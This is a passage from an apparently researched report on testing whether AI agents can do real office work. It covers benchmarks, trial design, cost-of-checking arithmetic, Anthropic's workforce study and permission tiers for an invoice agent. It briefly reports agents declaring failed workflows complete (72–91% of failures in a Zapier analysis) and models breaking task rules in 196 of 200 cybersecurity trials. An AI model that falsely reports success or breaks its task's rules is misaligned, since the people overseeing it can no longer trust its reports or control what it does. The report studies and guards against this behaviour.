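Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

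The tests leave out some of the agents' successes. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If a benchmark drops each task that agents master, its average will understate how much of the organisation's work they can do. The sample is also small and comes from one research organisation.

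### Professional assignments

OpenAI released GDPval, a test of everyday professional work, in September 2025. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the test's tasks came from 44 occupations and were written by people with an average of 14 years' experience in their field. Experts compared a model's output with a person's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or the two were equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year.

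The experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time on a sample that SemiAnalysis, a research company, cites in its criticism of GDPval. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other.

OpenAI now uses a successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from sectors such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra and had the highest score of the models OpenAI tested. The benchmark is internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

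SemiAnalysis published its GDPx benchmark on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, software, finance and law, and allows agents up to eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists the top three models as Claude Opus 5.5 (12%), Gemini 4 Carbon (10.9%) and GPT-6 Astra (9.6%). Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

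In one of the finance tasks, according to Under30CEO, a fund is buying roughly 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts it needs, as a junior associate would.

DAYJOB: Tax, from the data company Surge AI, is a benchmark of 50 assignments in American tax practice. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), the median assignment comes with 30 files, which may include tax returns, payroll records and photographs of handwritten receipts. In one assignment, the client believes that his company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' movements shows them working in five states. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the assignment's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6%.

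In another DAYJOB assignment, Anna wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. She moved out in August 2024. American homeowners can avoid tax on up to $250,000 of the gain if they have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates met the rule, but didn't mention that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra model missed this deadline in all five attempts, and Anthropic's Opus found it in all five.

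Anna had asked only about two dates, and the agent answered that question correctly. Surge AI counts the omission against the agent because a good tax adviser would warn her anyway. Whether that is a fair test depends on the job. A firm that wants an agent to check dates for a qualified adviser could accept an answer that would be inadequate for a client.

The companies behind these benchmarks also have a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI benefits when its own models score well. Surge AI sells training data and experts' services to AI developers, and the 14 start-ups that wrote GDPx's tasks also sell training data. These sellers benefit when tests expose weaknesses, because an AI company may buy data to fix them. These interests don't show that the results are wrong, but a buyer should check the tasks and pass marks before relying on a headline score.

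### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What counts as a pass | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | A client's brief and the files for the project | Work at least as good as the professional's | 41.3% |
| Epoch AI's tasks, October 2026 | A task from Epoch AI's own work, with context to gather | All the requirements for an employee's work | No passes; 65% of requirements met |
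| GDPx | A simulated workplace, in some tasks with thousands of files | Completion of the expert-written task | 12% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | A client's request and a folder of records | At least 95% of the criteria | 10.8% |

Much of the difficulty of office work is finding out what the job requires. SemiAnalysis slightly overstates the case when it criticises GDPval for putting all the necessary information in the prompt. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a GDPval task in which the agent prepares a quote for medical equipment from a customer's request and a price list, but has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. In a task from another benchmark, the agent has to work out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a training programme, using a folder that also contains files about unrelated projects. An agent that does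 well on the first kind of task may still use the wrong file in the second.

GDPx and RLI also cover different occupations, so missing context can't explain the whole gap between 12% and 41%. Tamindir reports that safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether a model behaves as intended). Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would be first. A firm that does no work in these fields should leave them out when it compares agents.

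The pass mark can change a score even if the work stays the same. Suppose each task has 20 requirements, and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average partial credit is 90%, but it meets at least 19 of the 20, which is DAYJOB's pass mark of 95%, on only 39% of tasks, and all 20 on only 12%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, which would narrow these differences, but a buyer still can't compare a partial-credit score with a pass rate.

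The benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra differ in how they score flawed work. The model leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that this measure gives partial credit. On a legal benchmark in the same announcement, one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for the whole assignment to zero.

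RLI compares the agent's work with one professional's rather than with a fixed list of requirements, so the standard is lower if the professional did a mediocre job. A checklist applies the same standard whoever does the work, and a human expert might miss some of its items too.

All of these tests end when the agent hands over a piece of work. A bookkeeper in an ongoing job also has to remember what a client agreed last month, notice that a supplier has changed its bank details and ask a colleague about an odd payment. Transformer found that models did less well in occupations that depend on connections built over time or on working out what a client really wants. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. A high score on single pieces of work is therefore good evidence that an agent can produce similar work,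 but much weaker evidence that it can do the whole job of the person who used to produce it.

### Testing an agent on past work

A firm can get better evidence by testing an agent on past jobs whose correct results it already knows. TechRadar's *What if we treated the Nvidia GB10 as an employee* describes a trial at the technology site Serve The Home, which wanted to automate its reports on article views, video engagement and newsletters. The site tested different models on about 1,000 requests from 2015 to 2025 with known results. The smaller models handled simple requests well but made more errors on complex ones.

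Small error rates add up when a job takes many steps. If a job has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. At Serve The Home, each request needed several calls to the model. Larger models exceeded 99.9% accuracy per step, and errors went from weekly to roughly yearly. The site built a fixed sequence of steps, which is easier to test than an agent that chooses its own.

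Few firms have a thousand clean records for a task, but the same method works on a smaller scale. For an agent that processes invoices, like the accounts-payable agent described earlier, a trial could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the pass mark before seeing any results.** It should say which errors the firm can tolerate, such as an untidy summary, and which fail the whole task, such as a match to the wrong purchase order. Ho's question, whether he would use the result in practice, is a good starting point.
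2. **Draw past invoices at random.** If staff choose the examples, they may pick the clearest ones. Difficult cases need a sample of their own. If one invoice in 20 has a discrepancy, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none.
3. **Recreate the start of the job.** The agent should get the same disorganised files that a new employee would get, as Under30CEO recommends. Staff must remove the old result and any later emails that reveal it. The agent should work on a copy of the firm's systems, so that it can't send a message or schedule a payment.
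4. **Run each task several times.** The model, the instructions and the spending limit should stay the same throughout.
5. **Grade blind.** Someone removes names and obvious formatting differences, then mixes the agent's results with those of the staff who did the work originally. The graders should know the job but shouldn't be assessing their own past work. Two graders who score separately will show how clear the pass mark is.
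6. **Check what the agent did as well as what it reported.** The graders should look at the records it changed, the files it opened and any rules it broke.

The last step matters because agents often report success when they have failed. AutomationBench, a test from the workflow-automation company Zapier, measures how well agents complete workflows across several business programs. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of failed tasks in which an Opus model declared the task done 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 84% and a Gemini model 91%. Success rates have since risen, but the best agent in November still failed nearly half the workflows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives success rates of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2 that month. An agent can also complete a task in an unacceptable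 way. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

Running the same task several times shows whether an agent is consistent, since an agent that succeeds in one demonstration may fail on the same request later. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%.

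### What 18 successes out of 20 means

Suppose the agent processes 20 randomly chosen invoices, once each, and handles 18 correctly. Its success rate in the trial is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for its rate on all such invoices runs from 68% to 99%. An agent with a true rate of 68% would still get 18 or more right in about one trial out of 40, and one with a true rate of 99% would get 18 or fewer right about as rarely.

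The trial is strong evidence that the agent fails less than half the time, since an agent that failed half the time would pass 18 or more in only about one trial in 5,000. But it doesn't show that the agent is right nine times out of ten, and a firm with 500 invoices a month could have from about 6 to about 160 failures. Nor would the trial show that the agent is better than a rival that passed 15, because the rival's interval of 51% to 91% overlaps the agent's.

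More tasks narrow the range:

| Result | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 18 out of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 20 out of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 180 out of 200 | 85% to 94% |

Under30CEO suggests testing vendors on five real tasks. Five tasks are enough to reject an agent that fails most of them, but an agent that passes all five might still fail half of the firm's work.

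The intervals apply only if the tasks are a random sample of the work to come and one result doesn't affect another. A firm that tests the agent on 20 invoices from one supplier would learn little about how it handles other suppliers' invoices. Running each of the 20 invoices five times gives 100 results but still only 20 invoices, so the firm can't use the narrower interval for 100 separate tasks. Repeated runs do show whether the agent fails on the same invoices every time. If it does, staff may be able to identify that type of invoice and handle it themselves. They can't do this if the agent fails on different invoices in each run.

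The count also gives every failure the same weight, although one may be a misspelt name and the other an invoice matched to the wrong order. The firm should examine each failure and record how long it took to find and correct, since that time affects whether delegating the work is worthwhile. It should also keep the test invoices so that it can retest the agent when the vendor updates the model. Updates are frequent, and a new version may get some invoices wrong that the old one handled correctly, even if it fixes the two earlier failures.

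## When handing work over saves time and money

Testing an agent on past work shows how often it succeeds and how long people take to fix its failures. To find out whether delegation is cheaper than having staff do the work, a firm also has to count the time staff spend instructing the agent and checking its work, and the cost of mistakes nobody notices.

### The cost of a delegated task

The expected cost of delegating one task is:

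C = S + A + V + (1 − q)R + mH

- S is the cost of specifying the task, mostly someone's time spent writing instructions and collecting files.
- A is the cost of running the agent.
- V is the cost of checking the result.
- q is the chance that the checker accepts the result.
- R is the cost of repair when the checker doesn't accept it, whether someone corrects the work or starts again.
- m is the chance that a harmful error passes the check, minus the chance that a person doing the job would have let one through.
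- H is the cost of such an error.

Delegation saves money if C is lower than the cost of a person doing the same task. The firm must also spread the agent's setup cost over all the tasks it delegates.

In this invented example, a task takes a person four hours at $60 an hour, which comes to $240. If an agent does the task instead, the person spends 15 minutes writing instructions ($15) and 45 minutes checking the result ($45), and the agent costs $10 to run. The person rejects 40% of the results, and each of those costs $200 to repair, which adds an average of $80 per task. Delegation therefore costs $150 on average, a saving of $90.

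Now suppose that 2% of the delegated tasks contain a hidden error that a person would not have made, and that each error costs $5,000. This adds $100 to the average cost of delegating a task, raising it to $250, which is $10 more than paying a person to do it.

The hidden errors also raise the break-even value of q from 0.15 to 0.65. Without them, the agent can fail on 85% of tasks before the firm loses money. A small trial gives a rough estimate of q but little information about m, since a sample of 20 tasks has a 67% chance of containing none of these errors.

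The firm can reduce m by spending more on V. Suppose that each further half hour of checking finds half of the harmful errors that remain:

| Checking time | V | Harmful errors that pass | mH | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $45 | 2% | $100 | $250 |
| 75 minutes | $75 | 1% | $50 | $230 |
| 105 minutes | $105 | 0.5% | $25 | $235 |
| 135 minutes | $135 | 0.25% | $12.50 | $252.50 |

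The totals leave out the cost of fixing the additional errors found, which would add $2 to $3.50. The total cost is lowest with a little over 75 minutes of checking, at which point delegation again costs less than having the person do the work. If the hidden error cost only $500, the first extra half hour of checking would cost $30 and save $5, so the firm should not add it.

### How much checking is worth its cost

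Lijo (2026) similarly assumes in *Counting the Bandages* that the longer a reviewer looks, the less likely it is that an error remains, with diminishing returns. In this model, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is low enough. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours of work. Checking then saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that its agent is below this rate, a firm needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

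In the model, a better agent does not reduce the number of errors that reach the customer, as long as the agent's error rate is above the threshold and the reviewer always checks for the most economical length of time. The reviewer checks a better agent's work less, so the firm saves time but just as many errors get through. To get fewer errors at the same stakes, the firm has to make checking easier, for example by requiring a source beside every figure.

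The result depends on the reviewer knowing how often the agent is wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it looked up all nine figures and caught every error. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up about two, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the experiment's assumptions, skipping lookups saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. The experiment covered only one AI model and doesn't show how people behave.

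Some evidence on people comes from an experiment with management consultants, which Lijo reanalysed. The researchers chose a task that GPT-4, a 2023 model, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per hundred answers, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. The consultants used an assistant rather than an agent, and today's models are much better, but a firm can do the same calculation for an agent if it records both time and errors.

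### What checking does to the savings on professional tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used almost the same formula in *GDPval*, which introduced the benchmark of that name. They estimated that a professional's work on one of 220 tasks cost $361 on average, while checking a model's version cost $86. GPT-5 produced a version for less than a dollar, which made it 474 times cheaper than the professional. Once the cost of checking every result and redoing the unsatisfactory ones was included, delegating to GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the professional do the work, and delegating to the older GPT-4o cost more.

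These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Patwardhan and colleagues counted GPT-5's work as satisfactory only if experts preferred it to the professional's, which happened 39% of the time, and assumed that someone redid the rest from scratch. But when other experts reviewed the work that had lost, they most often judged it acceptable, though weaker, so a firm could have used much of it. On the other hand, they rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, for example because it recommended fraud. The calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes and the time needed to write the instructions.

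GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a better model would raise q but would not by itself lower V. Even if the professional accepted every result, the $86 for checking would limit the saving to a factor of about 4.2. Lijo calculates a similar limit for time. Checking takes 27% as long as doing the task, so delegation can't make the work more than about 3.6 times faster until checking gets faster.

Agents can cost more to run than they did in GDPval. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, which is more than many employers pay a professional for a day. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the price of automation is falling faster than the price of human checking. As agents take on longer and more complex tasks, this puts pressure on firms to use work that nobody has verified. In the invented example, the firm would save $10 per task if the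 agent became free, but $45 if it stopped checking the work. It would pay for the missed errors later, perhaps out of another department's budget.

Failures also reduce estimates for the whole economy. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic lowered its estimate of what widespread AI use could add to annual growth in American labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points. Allowing for tasks on which Claude failed reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2, and allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up reduced it further, to between 0.6 and 0.8. The success rates are from November 2025, so they are out of date, but the reduction for essential tasks would remain even if Claude never failed.

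### Timing developers with and without AI

All of these calculations combine separate estimates. Timing people on real work, with and without AI, is more direct. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this with 16 experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought that AI had made them faster, misjudging its effect by about 40 percentage points. A firm that relies on its employees' impressions could therefore be wrong about whether an agent saves time.

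Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found that the 19% slowdown describes a typical task, while total hours rose by 24%. Developers also spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections after review when they had used AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not, though this difference could be due to chance. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody can tell which tasks AI sped up. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. A trial like this can show a firm whether delegation saves time on average. To find out which types of task it speeds up, the firm has to sort tasks by type before the trial starts and compare the averages for each type.

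METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore applies to tools that have since been replaced, and the second trial doesn't establish how large the gain is now.

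The second trial also had a problem that any firm timing delegated work will face. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long the first task had taken them. Waiting time adds to the firm's cost of running the agent only if employees can't use it for other work.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues published the most detailed account so far of a company that delegates on a large scale. They combined Anthropic's employment records, usage data, calendars, internal messages, hiring assessments and staff surveys with 17 interviews.

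Agents' working hours exceeded employees' hours for the first time in March 2026. By August, the ratio had reached six to one for agents that employees directed themselves, and 19 to one in the research departments, according to Financial Express. The ratio compares running times, so six to one is equivalent to six agents running throughout an employee's working hours. It doesn't mean that the agents did six times as much work. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and counted all of the agents' running time, including that of any subagents they had started, except for waits of more than 30 minutes.

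Output per employee rose in every department for which Financial Express gives figures:

| Measure | May 2026 as a multiple of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |

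Commits increased the most, but they are the weakest measure of value here, since a commit can be any size and an agent can easily produce more of them. The number of processed invoices is closer to a count of finished work, and it rose much less. Other factors may also have contributed to the increases, since Anthropic tripled in size within a year and salespeople may close more deals because more customers want the product.

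To isolate the agents' effect, the researchers followed 192 engineers who had started using coding agents and compared them with 74 who had not. The first group produced much more code after they started. But the engineers chose whether to use agents, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to.

Wilmers and colleagues also checked quality and found that AI-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted, reversed or removed because of a bug. This is reassuring about errors that someone has found, but it is weaker evidence about m, because code with an undiscovered error stays in place.

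Research on developers at other companies suggests that published software increases much less than the amount of code written. Diario TI cites a working paper by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 500,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools were associated with 240% more commits and 80% more projects, but only 30% more published releases. The paper compares matched groups rather than running a randomised trial, and each release may now contain more than it used to.

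Employees' own reports are also more modest than the commit figures. In a staff survey in April, 27% said Claude had made them more productive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). Another 20% said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes.

As with its usage figures, Anthropic is reporting on its own product and on unusually expert users. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that two of the four authors are economists at the company, while Wilmers is a professor at MIT and Catipon works at the software company Atlassian. The four caution that much of what Anthropic does would not work across the economy. Other firms may be more likely to share Anthropic's problems than its gains, since a firm with less experience is unlikely to find supervision easier.

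### Human attention as the limit

The biggest of those problems is a shortage of human attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. Even an infinitely fast agent could therefore shorten these sessions by only a fifth. The employees may have been busy with other agents during the waits, since one person can have several sessions open but answer only one agent at a time.

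Supervising agents has also become part of the work. The share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. This includes writing instructions, building systems to track the agents, coordinating several at once and reviewing their output, which are the S and V of the formula. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many hours the work took. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a study of customers of the AI company Perplexity, found a similar change. People who use Perplexity's agent spend less time carrying out the steps of a task and more time specifying goals and checking results.

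Nobody at Anthropic can be reading everything the agents write. Reading it all would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week, according to the study's estimate in Financial Express. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it would take non-technical employees about half their working week. Employees must be choosing what to look at, and the value of m depends on how well they choose.

Agents didn't reduce meeting time either. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meetings also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. According to Infobae, Anthropic says people now meet to confirm decisions that one person used to make alone.

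If attention is scarce, a firm should count people's minutes as well as dollars. In the invented example without hidden errors, a delegated task takes an employee 15 minutes to specify, 45 to check and, on average, 80 to repair. That totals 140 minutes, compared with 240 without delegation, so the employee could complete about 17 tasks in a 40-hour week instead of 10. Running more agents at once would not raise this number. Halving the checking time would raise it to about 20, and an acceptance rate of 90% would raise it to about 30.

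The employee must also be able to judge the work. Peter McCrory, one of the Anthropic economists behind the workforce study, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can compile an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He added that AI saves the most time on complex tasks, where Claude also struggles most. A firm may therefore save the most on tasks that only its most experienced people can check.

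### Repairs by freelancers

In a survey of digital freelancers by the research arm of PYMNTS and the staffing company WorkWhile, 36.6% said clients had asked them to fix or finish work produced by AI. PYMNTS's *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* also reports that 28.7% had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Even so, 45% had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less.

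These are shares of freelancers who had received such a request at least once, so they don't show how much AI-made work needs repair. But a client who compares only the agent's price with the freelancer's will overestimate the saving if the freelancer then has to repair the result. In the invented example, the repair costs $200 and the whole task $240, so the agent's draft saves the freelancer about 17% of the work. That is too little to justify a client's demand to pay half the usual fee.

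### Who will check the work later

People usually learn to check work by first doing it themselves, often in junior jobs whose tasks are now the easiest to delegate. Junior employees made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by the time of the workforce study. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. When asked in April 2026, about one in three managers in machine learning said that AI had reduced their hiring, as did about one in five in software engineering.

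These percentages alone don't show that Anthropic hires fewer juniors than before. NDTV points out that technical hiring still grew in absolute terms. If the number of technical hires had tripled along with the company, 9% of the new total would be as many people as 27% of the old one. But advertised junior positions have fallen sharply since December 2025, so the number of junior hires may now be falling too.

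Anthropic says it wants experienced staff. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, that a senior researcher used to need a large team to run experiments and that Claude now runs them. He said this has made intuition more valuable, and he expects the same change in the rest of the economy.

This can be sensible for a single firm, which has to pay a junior's salary now, while the benefit of the training comes years later and may go to another employer. If most firms do the same, they will eventually compete for a shrinking group of people who can check an agent's work, and V will rise. Juniors who are hired may also learn less from the people around them. In an earlier Anthropic study of its staff, some engineers said that working more with AI meant working less with colleagues.

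Data from other companies show a decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the cause is disputed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and risen by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

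The Stanford researchers then sorted occupations by how people use Claude for their tasks, using the categories of Anthropic's Economic Index. Employment of young workers had fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where a larger share of use was automation. The share of collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment. This is consistent with delegation, rather than AI use in general, replacing junior work. But it is a correlation, and the sample excludes firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it would miss young people who found jobs at new companies.

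Other studies disagree about the cause, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises several of them:

- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring.
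- Tucker found that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT.
- The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment.

The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that AI is responsible, because firms that encourage AI use should then have lost more junior jobs. But encouraging staff to use a chatbot is different from delegating work to agents, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of delegation. The findings on total employment are easier to reconcile, because workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in Stanford's sample and a decline among them would barely change the total. McCrory wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far, according to Fortune (2026). In March, he and a colleague had found tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed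 occupations, as TechInformed reported.

These data cannot yet show a shortage of reviewers, because someone who failed to get a junior job in 2025 would not have started reviewing other people's work until several years later. The workforce study recommends that governments provide retraining and income support. It acknowledges, in a passage quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, that protecting current employees does not help people a company never hires.

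A firm could also keep some of the work for juniors and treat the extra cost as a training expense. In the invented example, delegation saves $90 a task when there are no hidden errors. If a junior did one task in ten by hand at the same $240, the firm would give up an average of $9 per task, plus the time a senior colleague spent checking the junior's work.

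## Giving the agent its task and its permissions

A firm that has decided to delegate a job still has to tell the agent what to deliver and choose which data and actions it may use. These permissions limit the damage if the agent misreads its instructions or if text written by someone else misleads it.

### Writing the specification

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists what a task statement contains: the objective, the constraints, the resources, the permissions and the conditions under which the work counts as complete. A standing duty, such as watching an inbox, has no final delivery, so its specification also needs the conditions the agent must maintain, the period it covers, and the criteria for ending or renewing it.

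Suppose the manager of an accounts-payable agent like Heath Ledger writes, "Clear the backlog of supplier invoices by the end of the month." An agent could follow this instruction by scheduling every invoice for payment, including the disputed ones. It could also reject all the difficult ones, or email every supplier for a new copy. A repaired version settles these points in advance:

| Part | Repaired instruction |
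|---|---|
| Outcome | For each of the 140 invoices in the backlog folder, prepare a packet with the matching purchase order, any discrepancies, and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. |
| Acceptance test | Every invoice appears exactly once, every amount links to its source page, and the total agrees with the ledger. A clerk will check 20 packets at random and return the batch if any invoice has the wrong order. |
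| Money and time | Spend no more than $150 on computing. Deliver by noon on 18 December, finished or not. |
| What not to touch | Supplier bank details, the payment run and the payroll folder. |
| When to stop and ask | Ask about an invoice if its order is missing, if the amounts differ by more than 2%, or if the supplier's bank details have changed. Continue with the other invoices in the meantime. |

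The repaired version still leaves the method to the agent. It takes longer to write, but the manager can reuse most of it for the next backlog.

The acceptance test can also show whether a task is ready to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which the principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divides it into smaller parts until each part has a test. For example, "improve our relations with suppliers" has no such test, so the principal might delegate a part that does, such as "list the suppliers we paid late this year, with dates". The method works less well for a strategy memo, because every part may pass its test while the argument as a whole fails. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks need a person to state preferences and give feedback over several rounds.

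Tomašev and colleagues cite research from aviation and medicine in which senior people overestimated what their juniors knew and gave them incomplete instructions, while the juniors hesitated to object. Models trained to follow instructions may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, so a principal shouldn't count on the agent to notice that a rule is missing.

### Sorting actions into tiers

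A specification covers one job, while permissions usually apply to every job the agent does. A firm can sort the agent's possible actions into four tiers by asking how easily someone can reverse the action, what a mistake would cost, whether it affects anyone outside the firm, and how easily someone can check it. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Tier | Actions | Reason |
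|---|---|---|
| Allowed freely | Read invoices and purchase orders; draft packets | Nothing changes outside the agent's own folder, and a clerk can check a draft quickly. |
| Allowed within limits | Schedule invoices under $500 that match their orders exactly, up to $5,000 a day | Staff can remove an invoice before the payment run, and the limits cap the loss. |
| Allowed after approval | Email a supplier; schedule larger invoices; release payments | A supplier may act on an email at once, and recovering money is hard. |
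| Forbidden | Change a supplier's bank details; delete records | One wrong change could divert every later payment or destroy the evidence of a mistake. |

The criteria can conflict. A mistaken email to a supplier may do little harm, but nobody can take it back. Doing badly on one criterion should usually be enough to move an action to a stricter tier. Approval helps only if the approver can tell a good action from a bad one in the time available. If not, the firm should narrow the action until someone can check it, or forbid it.

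An agent needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. With only a $500 maximum per invoice, an agent that wrongly scheduled 100 invoices overnight could commit almost $50,000.

No list of permissions covers everything an agent might try. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring approval for anything the policy neither allows nor forbids. This saves the firm from writing a rule for every case, but frequent requests can lead people to approve them without reading. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would give the agent access only when needed and remove it when the task ends. They would allow standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse.

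The firm also has to decide how to enforce the tiers. Tiers written only in the agent's prompt work only as long as the model interprets and follows them correctly. An instruction such as "Do not reveal sensitive data" leaves the model to determine what is sensitive, whereas ordinary software can make a folder read-only whatever the model produces. South and colleagues therefore recommend machine-readable rules about data and tools as the foundation, with plain-language instructions as additional guidance.

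Few managers can write machine-readable rules, so South and colleagues propose that a language model translate plain-language instructions into them. In their example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a policy that lists the project's folders and blocks one called "financials2023", and the user reviews it before it takes effect. The user might miss an error in a long policy, and the block would not cover a financial folder created the next year. South and colleagues leave testing the translation to future work.

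### Giving the agent its own credentials

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its principal's login. The agent can then do everything the principal can, and the service records the agent's actions under the principal's name. To stop the agent, the principal may have to change a password that other programs also use.

A shared login also hides what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal as the doctor. The portal opens a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had logged in with its own credentials that described its limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

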